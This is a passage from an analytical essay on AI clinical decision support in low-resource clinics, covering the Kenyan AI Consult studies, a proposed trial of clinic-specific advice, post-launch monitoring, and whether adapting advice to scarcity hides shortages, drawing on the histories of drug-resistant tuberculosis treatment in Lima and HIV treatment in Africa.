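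*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The panel knew what resources the clinics had, so its grades could partly reflect feasibility.

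After a one-month introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The 13% reduction implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so roughly one more patient in 14 received treatment without a serious fault. Errors in choosing tests fell by 10%, but that result became uncertain after adjustment for differences between clinicians.

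These results are better than those Nigeria's on-site physicians reported, but the Kenyan graders saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller record can make the same care look better. Two graders who read the notes from the same visit agreed only fairly well on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped write it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were no better. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

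The randomized trial that followed measured patients' outcomes much more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

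| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult, but the odds ratio was 0.77 after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Zimmerman, for example, saw 23% of the AI patients and 9% of the others. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

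### What the interval allows

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% rise. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval just excludes an effect that large, but not a cut of a third. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the results applied to all of them, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year at the central estimate, or cause about 400 at the least favourable end of the interval. The trial can't settle whether the tool works, although it makes a large harm unlikely for common problems. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*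 (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The family physicians again preferred the notes written with the tool and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. With the tool, antibiotics cost 15 US cents less per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. But the two groups did about equally well at using antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure and treating it.

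Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which may have hidden a benefit of the model. A rural clinic without such support might gain more, or it might gain less if it couldn't supply what the model recommended.

In 1,000 visits with a red alert, clinicians followed the advice fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The family physicians considered 92% of these alerts safe and appropriate, so bad advice can't explain most of the cases where clinicians didn't fully follow it. The paper doesn't report how often the obstacle was a missing drug or test.

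### The comparison that is still missing

None of these three studies compared the model's performance with and without information about the clinic's resources. In Nigeria, every prompt listed the available tests. In Kenya, AI Consult's instructions covered Penda's setting and local guidelines throughout. Staff feedback during the introductory month helped Penda stop the tool from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do, though clinicians still wanted it to cover more locally available drugs. The studies compared care with and without AI, so they can't show how much the local information contributed.

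Other recent trials in low-resource clinics have tested decision support as part of a larger change in care. *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho* compared care from community health workers, who used a digital support system, with care at health facilities. More patients started and stayed in care with the community health workers, and there were no apparent safety concerns, but the trial was too small for a firm conclusion. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination for high blood pressure. A trial that introduces software and a new kind of health worker together can't separate their effects.

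### A trial of the site profile

A trial to fill this gap could assign clinics at random to three arms:

- **Usual care.** The model runs in the background, but nobody sees its advice.
- **General advice.** The model knows the country, the national guidelines and the type of clinic.
- **Local advice.** The same model gets the same instructions, plus the entries from that clinic's site profile that bear on the patient, updated daily.

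The important comparison is between general and local advice. The usual-care arm would show whether either is better than usual care, but a trial with little money could leave that arm out.

Assigning whole clinics takes more patients than assigning individual clinicians, but it keeps the local version's information from reaching clinicians who use the general version. Within a clinic, a clinician who learns from the local version that the laboratory closes at noon will tell colleagues using the general version. Most of the clinics should be rural or public ones with frequent shortages, because at a well-supplied clinic the two versions would usually give the same advice.

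The software could also generate both versions at every visit and show only the one assigned to that clinic. Researchers could then check both against the day's stock and staffing. This would provide thousands of matched pairs at little extra cost and show how often the site profile changed the advice.

The main outcome should be the share of patients who received the best feasible option within seven days. Local clinicians would decide what that option was from the patient's record and the clinic's stock and staffing that day, without seeing the model's advice. Counting the share of recommendations carried out would be simpler, but it would favor models that needlessly rule out options. Given the disagreement in Nigeria, a physician should also examine a random sample of the patients in person.

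Researchers should also record completed referrals, costs to the family, needless restrictions, treatment failures and deaths. They should be wary of treating a patient's decision to seek care elsewhere as a sign of bad care, because some patients are apparently more satisfied when they are given a drug they don't need. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones.

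For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of patients in each arm is

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the expected proportions in the two arms. The *design effect* allows for the fact that patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar they are. With 50 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.05, it is 3.45. The table allows for losing 10% of patients. For treatment failure it uses a design effect of 1.5, the figure the Kenyan trial assumed.

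| Difference to detect | Clinics per arm | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible option received: 60% to 70% | 28 | 1,400 |
| Best feasible option received: 60% to 65% | 113 | 5,650 |
| Treatment failure: 2% to 1.5% | 360 | 18,000 |

The first version would need 84 clinics and 4,200 patients across all three arms, less than half the number of patients in the Kenyan trial. The starting figure of 60% is a guess, so a short pilot should measure it first. The pilot should also measure how often the two versions of the advice differ. If they differ for only 5% of patients, the site profile can't produce a 10-point improvement.

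A trial of this size couldn't detect a change in deaths. Its main outcome also relies on local clinicians being right about which option is best, and the FEAST trial showed that experts can be badly wrong about a familiar treatment. An independent safety committee should therefore review deaths and hospital admissions during the trial.

### Monitoring after launch

A successful trial doesn't guarantee that the software will keep working, because stock, staff and the model all change. Penda's AI Consult includes one useful measure, the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits that end with a red alert unresolved. Penda also ran the tool silently in the comparison group so it could calculate the rate there. In the first weeks the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups. After managers fixed technical problems, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers, the rate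 fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

That ranking could be unfair at a clinic with frequent shortages. If an alert calls for a drug the pharmacy doesn't have, a clinician can resolve it only by prescribing the drug anyway and sending the family to look for it. The software should therefore prompt for a reason, which can be given with a single tap, whenever someone declines an important recommendation.

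| Reason given | What to do |
|---|---|
| Out of stock | Mark the item as missing now and ask the pharmacist when it will return |
| Nobody free or trained | Correct the staffing entry for that shift |
| Patient couldn't pay | Check the recorded price and offer a cheaper option |
| Patient couldn't or wouldn't travel | Update the referral figures for that level of severity |
| Clinician disagreed | Ask a senior clinician to review the case; leave the site profile alone |

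Clinicians are more likely to report that a drug has run out than that it is back in stock. They will report a shortage because the software keeps recommending the drug, but once the profile lists it as missing, the recommendations stop and nobody has a reason to report its return. Over time the profile would accumulate false shortages, and the advice would become needlessly restrictive. Deliveries should therefore update the profile automatically where possible, and someone should regularly check a few of the items listed as missing. The software should also correct the entry when the pharmacy fills a prescription for a drug listed as missing.

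Referrals need follow-up outside the clinic. Penda's routine calls reached fewer than 40% of patients, while the trial's researchers, who rang every day until someone answered, lost about 1%. The trial had enrolled only people willing to take calls, so a clinic shouldn't expect to match that rate. But it would probably learn more by following up a small random sample persistently than by ringing everyone once. If the profile says that 80% of referred families reach the hospital, and the clinic traces 40 of them and finds that 27 or fewer arrived, the entry is probably wrong. If 80% were correct, a number that low would occur only about 4% of the time.

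Some events, such as a broken machine, a departing specialist, a price change or a flooded road, should trigger an update even if they happen only once. A new version of the model or its prompt should trigger a silent run and a repeat of the paired tests.

Clinics should also investigate every serious incident and check whether the clinician saw the advice. Staff at Penda filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 comparison, two of them about deaths. AI Consult had generated red alerts in both cases. One patient's clinician was in the comparison group, so the alerts were hidden. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, and the tool had recommended oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw that advice, because in the early weeks of the comparison, when the case occurred, red alerts did not always appear on screen and the software wasn't yet recording who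 had acknowledged them.

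## Deciding whether to adapt the advice or supply what is missing

Software that always recommends the best feasible option could make a shortage harder to see. Suppose a hospital has nobody to monitor patients on a strong drug. The software recommends a weaker one, the doctor prescribes it, and the record shows that the patient received the recommended treatment. A ministry that read a year of such records would conclude that the hospital was doing well and see no reason to pay for another nurse. This objection is more serious than most because it applies even when the software works as intended.

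### The case against fitting advice to scarcity

Economists had a version of this argument about Schumacher's intermediate technology. Akubue recounts in *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries* that a 1968 conference at Oxford discussed changing the name because "intermediate" sounded second-rate. The new name, "appropriate", didn't end the suspicion, which the economist Arghiri Emmanuel put in the title of his 1982 book, *Appropriate or Underdeveloped Technology?* Kaplinsky recalls in *Appropriate Technology* the accusation that such technology would confine poor countries to "servitude and poverty". Some critics saw it as a scheme by Western countries to stay ahead.

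Akubue argues that it makes no sense to call a technology inferior if people have chosen it because it is the best one for their circumstances. He adds that the opponents tend to be members of rich elites, who don't face deprivation themselves. His argument answers critics who think a poor village should have bought a tractor it couldn't run, but not those who object to the circumstances themselves. Akubue concedes much of their point, writing that development has to go beyond adapting to present conditions and change them.

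In medicine the same complaint is that doctors and officials apply a double standard, accepting reasons for withholding care from poor patients that they would never accept for rich ones. Software could spread this double standard without anyone choosing it. Rajesh and colleagues, whose MANANA system learns rules from Ugandan doctors' prescriptions, warn that a model that matches local practice may also learn local resource limits, and they list "amplification of inequitable local resource constraints" among the system's potential harms. If a referral hospital seldom prescribes a drug because families can't find it, smaller clinics that adopt the hospital's rules will seldom prescribe it either, even where families can find it.

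### Drug-resistant tuberculosis in Lima

Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis can no longer be cured with the two main drugs, isoniazid and rifampin. In the 1990s, patients in poor countries could hardly get treatment for it. Experts argued that the necessary laboratory tests and second-line drugs weren't cost-effective there, and that these countries lacked the infrastructure for such intensive care. Guidelines for poor settings instead recommended another standard course based largely on the drugs that had already failed.

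Socios En Salud, a non-governmental organization in northern Lima, tried the full treatment anyway, with American partners including the physician Paul Farmer. *Community-Based Therapy for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis in Lima, Peru* (Mitnick, Bayona and colleagues, 2003) describes the first 75 patients, who started treatment between August 1996 and February 1999. Their strains were resistant to a median of six drugs. A state laboratory in Massachusetts took about two months to test which drugs still worked. Each patient then took at least five drugs for at least 18 months as an outpatient, supervised by specially trained community health workers. The programme also gave limited help with food and money.

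Of the 66 patients who completed at least four months, treatment probably cured 55, or 83%, as high a rate as any hospital had reported. Another nine died within the first four months, so the cure rate among all 75 who started was 73%. A standard second-line regimen in Peru's national programme had cured 48%. That comparison is loose, because there was no control group, the Lima patients were young, few had other serious illnesses, and all had survived long enough to get their test results. Still, 55 probable cures are enough to refute the experts' claim that such treatment couldn't be delivered outside specialist hospitals. A later study, *Long-term Follow-up for Multidrug-resistant Tuberculosis*, found few relapses and most patients able to return to work or study.

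The experts were right about the price, though. Treatment cost an average of $15,681 per patient, about a tenth of what hospital treatment cost but far more than most national programmes could pay. The price fell after the medical charity MSF (Médecins Sans Frontières) combined many buyers' orders, negotiated for them and advanced money for bulk purchases. Cycloserine, one of the essential drugs, went from $3.38 to $0.14. By 2003, according to Mitnick and colleagues, similar patients cost about half as much to treat. Stop TB Partnership's *Life-Saving DR-TB Treatments Even More Affordable Following Newest Bedaquiline Price Decrease* (2025) reports that the most widely recommended regimen cost $284 a course in September 2025. That regimen uses newer drugs, and the figure leaves out the cost of care, so it isn't directly comparable with the $15,681.

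A treatment can be available and officially recommended but worse than it looks. A program built in 1996 to recommend whatever clinics had in stock would have recommended the standard retreatment, which probably did harm. Mitnick and colleagues think repeated courses caused further resistance. In a preliminary analysis of a larger group in Lima, resistance to three more drugs was three times as likely in patients who had already had two or more regimens. Resistance could also have led to some of the repeated treatment, since patients with resistant strains fail treatment and get more of it.

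The Lima programme also adapted a lot. Its staff insisted on the right drugs and tests, but they sent the samples abroad and used community health workers in place of a hospital ward. *Treatment outcomes from community-based drug resistant tuberculosis treatment programs* (Weiss, Chen and colleagues, 2014) described increasing evidence that treatment in the community was a feasible and cost-effective alternative to hospital care. So before software drops a preferred treatment as infeasible, it should check whether the clinic lacks the treatment itself or only the usual way of delivering it.

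### HIV treatment in Africa

In *HIV prevention before HAART in sub-Saharan Africa* (May 2002), Marseille, Hofmann and Kahn concluded that preventing HIV was at least 28 times more cost-effective than treating it with HAART, the combination of drugs that keeps the virus under control. They wanted the next large increases in funding to go mainly to prevention, with treatment largely confined to demonstration projects.

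Six kinds of prevention, such as ensuring a safe blood supply, cost an average of $12.50 for each year of healthy life gained. According to UCSF (2002), where two of the researchers worked, the figure for treatment was $350, the lowest price an Indian manufacturer had offered for a year's drugs. This understated the cost of treatment, since it assumed that delivering the drugs cost nothing and that patients never missed a dose.

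Critics were angry. The pharmacologist Vincent Idemyor, quoted in UPI's *AIDS prevention touted over treatment* (2002), said the researchers were implying that more than 25 million infected people should die. MSF's *Costing AIDS by prevention alone is simplistic* replied more calmly that prevention is almost always cheaper than care, however rich the country. This is the most useful form of the double-standards charge, since nobody in a rich country would accept the lower cost of prevention as a reason to leave HIV patients untreated.

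Eight months later President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years, largely to treat two million people. The US National Academy of Sciences estimates that the resulting programme, PEPFAR, has saved millions of lives. In the Center for Global Development's *How Economists got Africa’s AIDS Epidemic Wrong*, Justin Sandefur argues that economists went wrong by treating both the budget and the price of drugs as fixed. About $10 billion of Bush's request was new money. Sandefur reports that the White House was persuaded by evidence from people who had worked in places such as Uganda and Haiti that the treatment worked there at reasonable cost.

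The fall in prices is the best-known part of the story, and it is a little misleading.

| Year | Approximate cost of a year's HIV drugs for one patient |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $20,000 |
| 2002 | $350 (lowest generic offer) |
| 2006 | $200 (standard generic combination) |

Kapstein and Busby (2011), in *Making Markets for Merit Goods*, attribute the fall in drug prices to discounts for poor countries and competition from generic manufacturers. But most of the fall came before the 2002 paper, which already used the generic price. At the 2006 price from *Criteria for Drugs Used in Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Trials against HIV Infection*, prevention would still be 16 times more cost-effective, so cheaper drugs alone don't overturn the researchers' ranking.

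The benefits that the calculation left out probably matter more. Treatment makes patients less likely to infect others, a benefit that most studies ignored, according to *The Evolving Landscape of the Economics of HIV Treatment and Prevention*. Treatment also keeps people out of hospital. It is hard to say whether these benefits would have closed a sixteenfold gap, but two of the original researchers later reviewed treatment as a form of prevention in Kahn, Marseille and colleagues' *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy for Prevention* (2011).

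Some of Sandefur's colleagues disagree with him in the Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa’s AIDS Epidemic “Analytically Wrong”?*. They point out that a third of PEPFAR's initial money wasn't new, so it could have paid for something else. Similar efforts might also have cut the price of other treatments, as later happened with hepatitis C drugs, which became 90% cheaper. They think the decision-makers got lucky, and that the analysis should include possible price changes.

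South Africa better supports the fear that advice fitted to scarcity will be used to excuse it. According to *HAART* (2005), an estimated 370,000 people died of AIDS there in 2003, and the country was better placed than most of its neighbours to expand treatment. Yet the prevention-first studies gave some support to the government's apparent reluctance to expand it quickly, according to *The impact of reduced drug prices on the cost-effectiveness of HAART*. Advice about dividing too little aid money had become a reason for a government to hold back its own. The researchers hadn't hidden the need. Marseille told UCSF that a dime a day from every American would pay for prevention and a substantial amount of treatment, but anyone could quote the 28-to-1 ratio without mentioning this.

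Lima and PEPFAR show that a judgement of "unaffordable" can go out of date within a few years. We can't tell from them how often that happens, because people write about the cases that ended well and not about treatments that were unaffordable in 1996 and still are.

### The patient who is there today

A drop in price five years from now does not help someone who is ill today. The Lima patients had waited a median of 44 months between their first tuberculosis diagnosis and the start of individualized treatment, and they needed advice in the meantime.

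Advice that insists on better-equipped care can also cost families much more without improving the outcome. *Cost and Cost-Effectiveness of Smear-Positive Tuberculosis Treatment by Health Extension Workers* (Datiko and Lindtjørn, 2010) compared treatment at village health posts with treatment by general health workers at larger facilities, across randomized communities in southern Ethiopia. Outcomes were similar, but each successful treatment cost $61.70 in the community and $158.90 at a facility. Patients' own costs were 68% lower in the community, and their caregivers' costs were 80% lower.

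Doctors have to take scarcity into account, but they can be open about doing so. Even Farmer, who did as much as anyone to discredit the double standard, had to ration. Sandefur retells a story from Tracy Kidder's biography of Farmer, in which a boy in Haiti had a rare cancer and his only chance was an $18,500 flight to Boston and $100,000 of treatment. Farmer's organization didn't normally fly patients out, and he hesitated for days before agreeing. At the average cost in Lima, the same money would have treated seven people with resistant tuberculosis.

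### Recording the gap

Software can help today's patient and still reveal the shortage if it works out each recommendation twice, once with the clinic's actual resources and once with a fuller set. When the two recommendations differ, it shows the health worker both and logs the unmet need.

Someone has to decide what the fuller set contains. The country's own referral hospitals are a more practical standard than the best hospital in the world, because comparing against everything available there would produce an entry for nearly every patient, and nobody would read the log. The log also needs a separate list of effective treatments that nobody in the country can get, since the referral hospital standard alone would have missed the second-line tuberculosis drugs that Peru's hospitals didn't offer.

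Each entry should give the patient's condition and its severity, the preferred option, the option chosen, every missing item, the estimated difference in outcome and what happened afterwards. The missing items should be recorded together. If a patient needed both a drug and a nurse to monitor it, buying only the drug would achieve nothing, but someone who saw only a count of missing drugs would conclude that it would help.

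The log will miss people who stay at home because they know the clinic can't help them. It will also repeat any mistakes about what is preferable. A log based on the 2008 sepsis guideline would have listed activated protein C, a drug that turned out not to save lives, as missing at nearly every African hospital. A clinician should therefore review the largest entries before anyone spends money on them.

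If the log marks the prescriptions that doctors chose only because of a shortage, developers can also use it to exclude those prescriptions from the examples of good treatment that a system like MANANA learns from.

### What it would cost to close the gap

In the earlier example, treatment A succeeds in 68.6% of patients with monitoring, and treatment B, the best option without monitoring, succeeds in 59.4%. If monitoring costs $200 per patient, monitoring 100 patients costs $20,000 and yields 9.2 more successes, or about $2,170 per additional success. B is the right comparison because it is what the clinic would otherwise give. Someone seeking funding for monitoring could lower the figure to about $1,590 by comparing monitored A with unmonitored A, but a clinic following good advice would not give unmonitored A.

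The cost per patient depends on how many patients there are. Suppose the $200 is a share of one nurse's $20,000 salary. If the hospital logs only 40 suitable patients a year, it pays the same salary for 3.7 extra successes, or about $5,430 each. Without a log, a manager would have to guess the number of suitable patients.

The log also lets a hospital compare purchases. The figures below are invented.

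| What was missing | Cases in a year | Extra successes if supplied | Yearly cost | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for treatment A | 100 | 9.2 | $20,000 | $2,170 |
| A drug that kept running out | 60 | 3 | $600 | $200 |
| A CT scanner | 40 | 2 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Monitoring has the most entries, but the hospital should fix the drug supply first. It should probably leave the scanner until the price falls or a neighbouring hospital will share it.

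The same calculation can be run backwards to find a target price. If a ministry can get an extra success elsewhere for $1,000, monitoring is worth buying at $92 a patient or less. In *Cost thresholds for anticipated long‐acting HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis products*, Kaftan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate such prices for new HIV prevention drugs in South Africa, Zimbabwe and Kenya. Publishing a target price in 2002 would have been better than publishing a ratio, because the ministry would have known when to reconsider and sellers would have had a reason to lower their prices.

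One clinic's 60 patients are too few to interest a drug manufacturer, but a ministry could add up the logs of several hundred clinics and show the manufacturer how large an order to expect. MSF did roughly this by hand for tuberculosis drugs.

### Who should set the limits

Five groups could plausibly decide what counts as available, and each has a weakness.

| Who decides | What they know best | Risk if they decide alone |
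|---|---|---|
| Clinician | This patient and this shift | They may have stopped thinking about options they never see |
| Facility | Its stock, staff and budget | It may call a neglected service impossible |
| Ministry | National prices and the needs of other districts | Its rules may not fit a particular clinic |
| Insurer | What it will pay for | It saves money each time it says no |
| Developer | What the software can handle | It knows little about the clinic |

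It helps to separate facts from decisions about other people's health. The pharmacist should record whether the pharmacy has a drug today. Whoever holds the budget should decide whether the drug is worth its price, and record the decision with a name, a reason and a review date. Sandefur's critics at the Center for Global Development recommend open deliberation for large funding decisions. They would weigh cost-effectiveness alongside feasibility and fairness, and hear from the people who would receive the care. A small clinic can't hold a hearing about every drug, so it would need to start from the ministry's decisions. Its clinicians should be able to depart from those decisions for a particular patient if they give a reason.

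Developers should set as few limits as possible. They do have to refuse uses that their model can't handle, such as advising on children when it was trained only on data from adults. But if a developer quietly removes expensive options from every poor country's version, nobody in those countries made that decision or can reverse it.

### What to tell the patient

A clinician who gives B because the hospital can't monitor A should normally tell the patient so, and explain that A succeeds in about nine more patients out of 100, where the patient could get it, and what it would cost. Even a family the clinician believes could never pay may have help the clinician doesn't know about, such as a cousin with a spare room near the referral hospital.

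Clinicians have good reasons to say less about treatments that are hard to get. A family might sell its land for a small gain in the odds, or spend the patient's last months grieving over a treatment in another country. Giving the size of the benefit guards against the first danger, because a family told "nine in 100" may decide differently from one told "a better drug". Where the benefit is tiny or very uncertain, the clinician could reasonably wait to be asked. But habitual silence also harms other patients, because people can't campaign for a treatment they have never heard of. Sandefur notes that activists helped push down the price of HIV drugs.

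### Stopping payers from hiding behind the limits

An insurer or a ministry that wants to save money could have an expensive drug marked as unavailable, and the software would then recommend something cheaper as though the pharmacy had run out. The simplest defence is to make "out of stock", "unsafe here without monitoring" and "not covered by your insurer" separate entries in the site profile, and to let the payer change only the last. If the patient can't afford an uncovered drug, the software may still have to recommend the alternative. But it will show the health worker why, along with the drug's price and how to appeal, and it will log the case as a refusal to pay.

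Payers could still pressure the people who maintain the other entries, particularly if they also pay for the software. Every change should therefore show who made it and when it expires, and an outside auditor should compare a sample of "out of stock" entries with the pharmacy's own records.

Where a hospital treats patients of more than one insurer, an auditor can also use the log to compare their treatment. Suppose 50 of 100 patients with one insurer receive monitored A, but only 20 of 100 similar patients with another do. Both groups use the same pharmacy and nurses, so a shortage can't easily explain the gap, and chance would rarely produce one so large. At 9.2 points per patient, the 30 missed treatments mean nearly three fewer successes per 100 patients with the second insurer. In a country with a single payer, there is no second group to compare, so the auditor would have to look for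 options that began to be logged as unavailable soon after a budget cut, even though they were still in stock.
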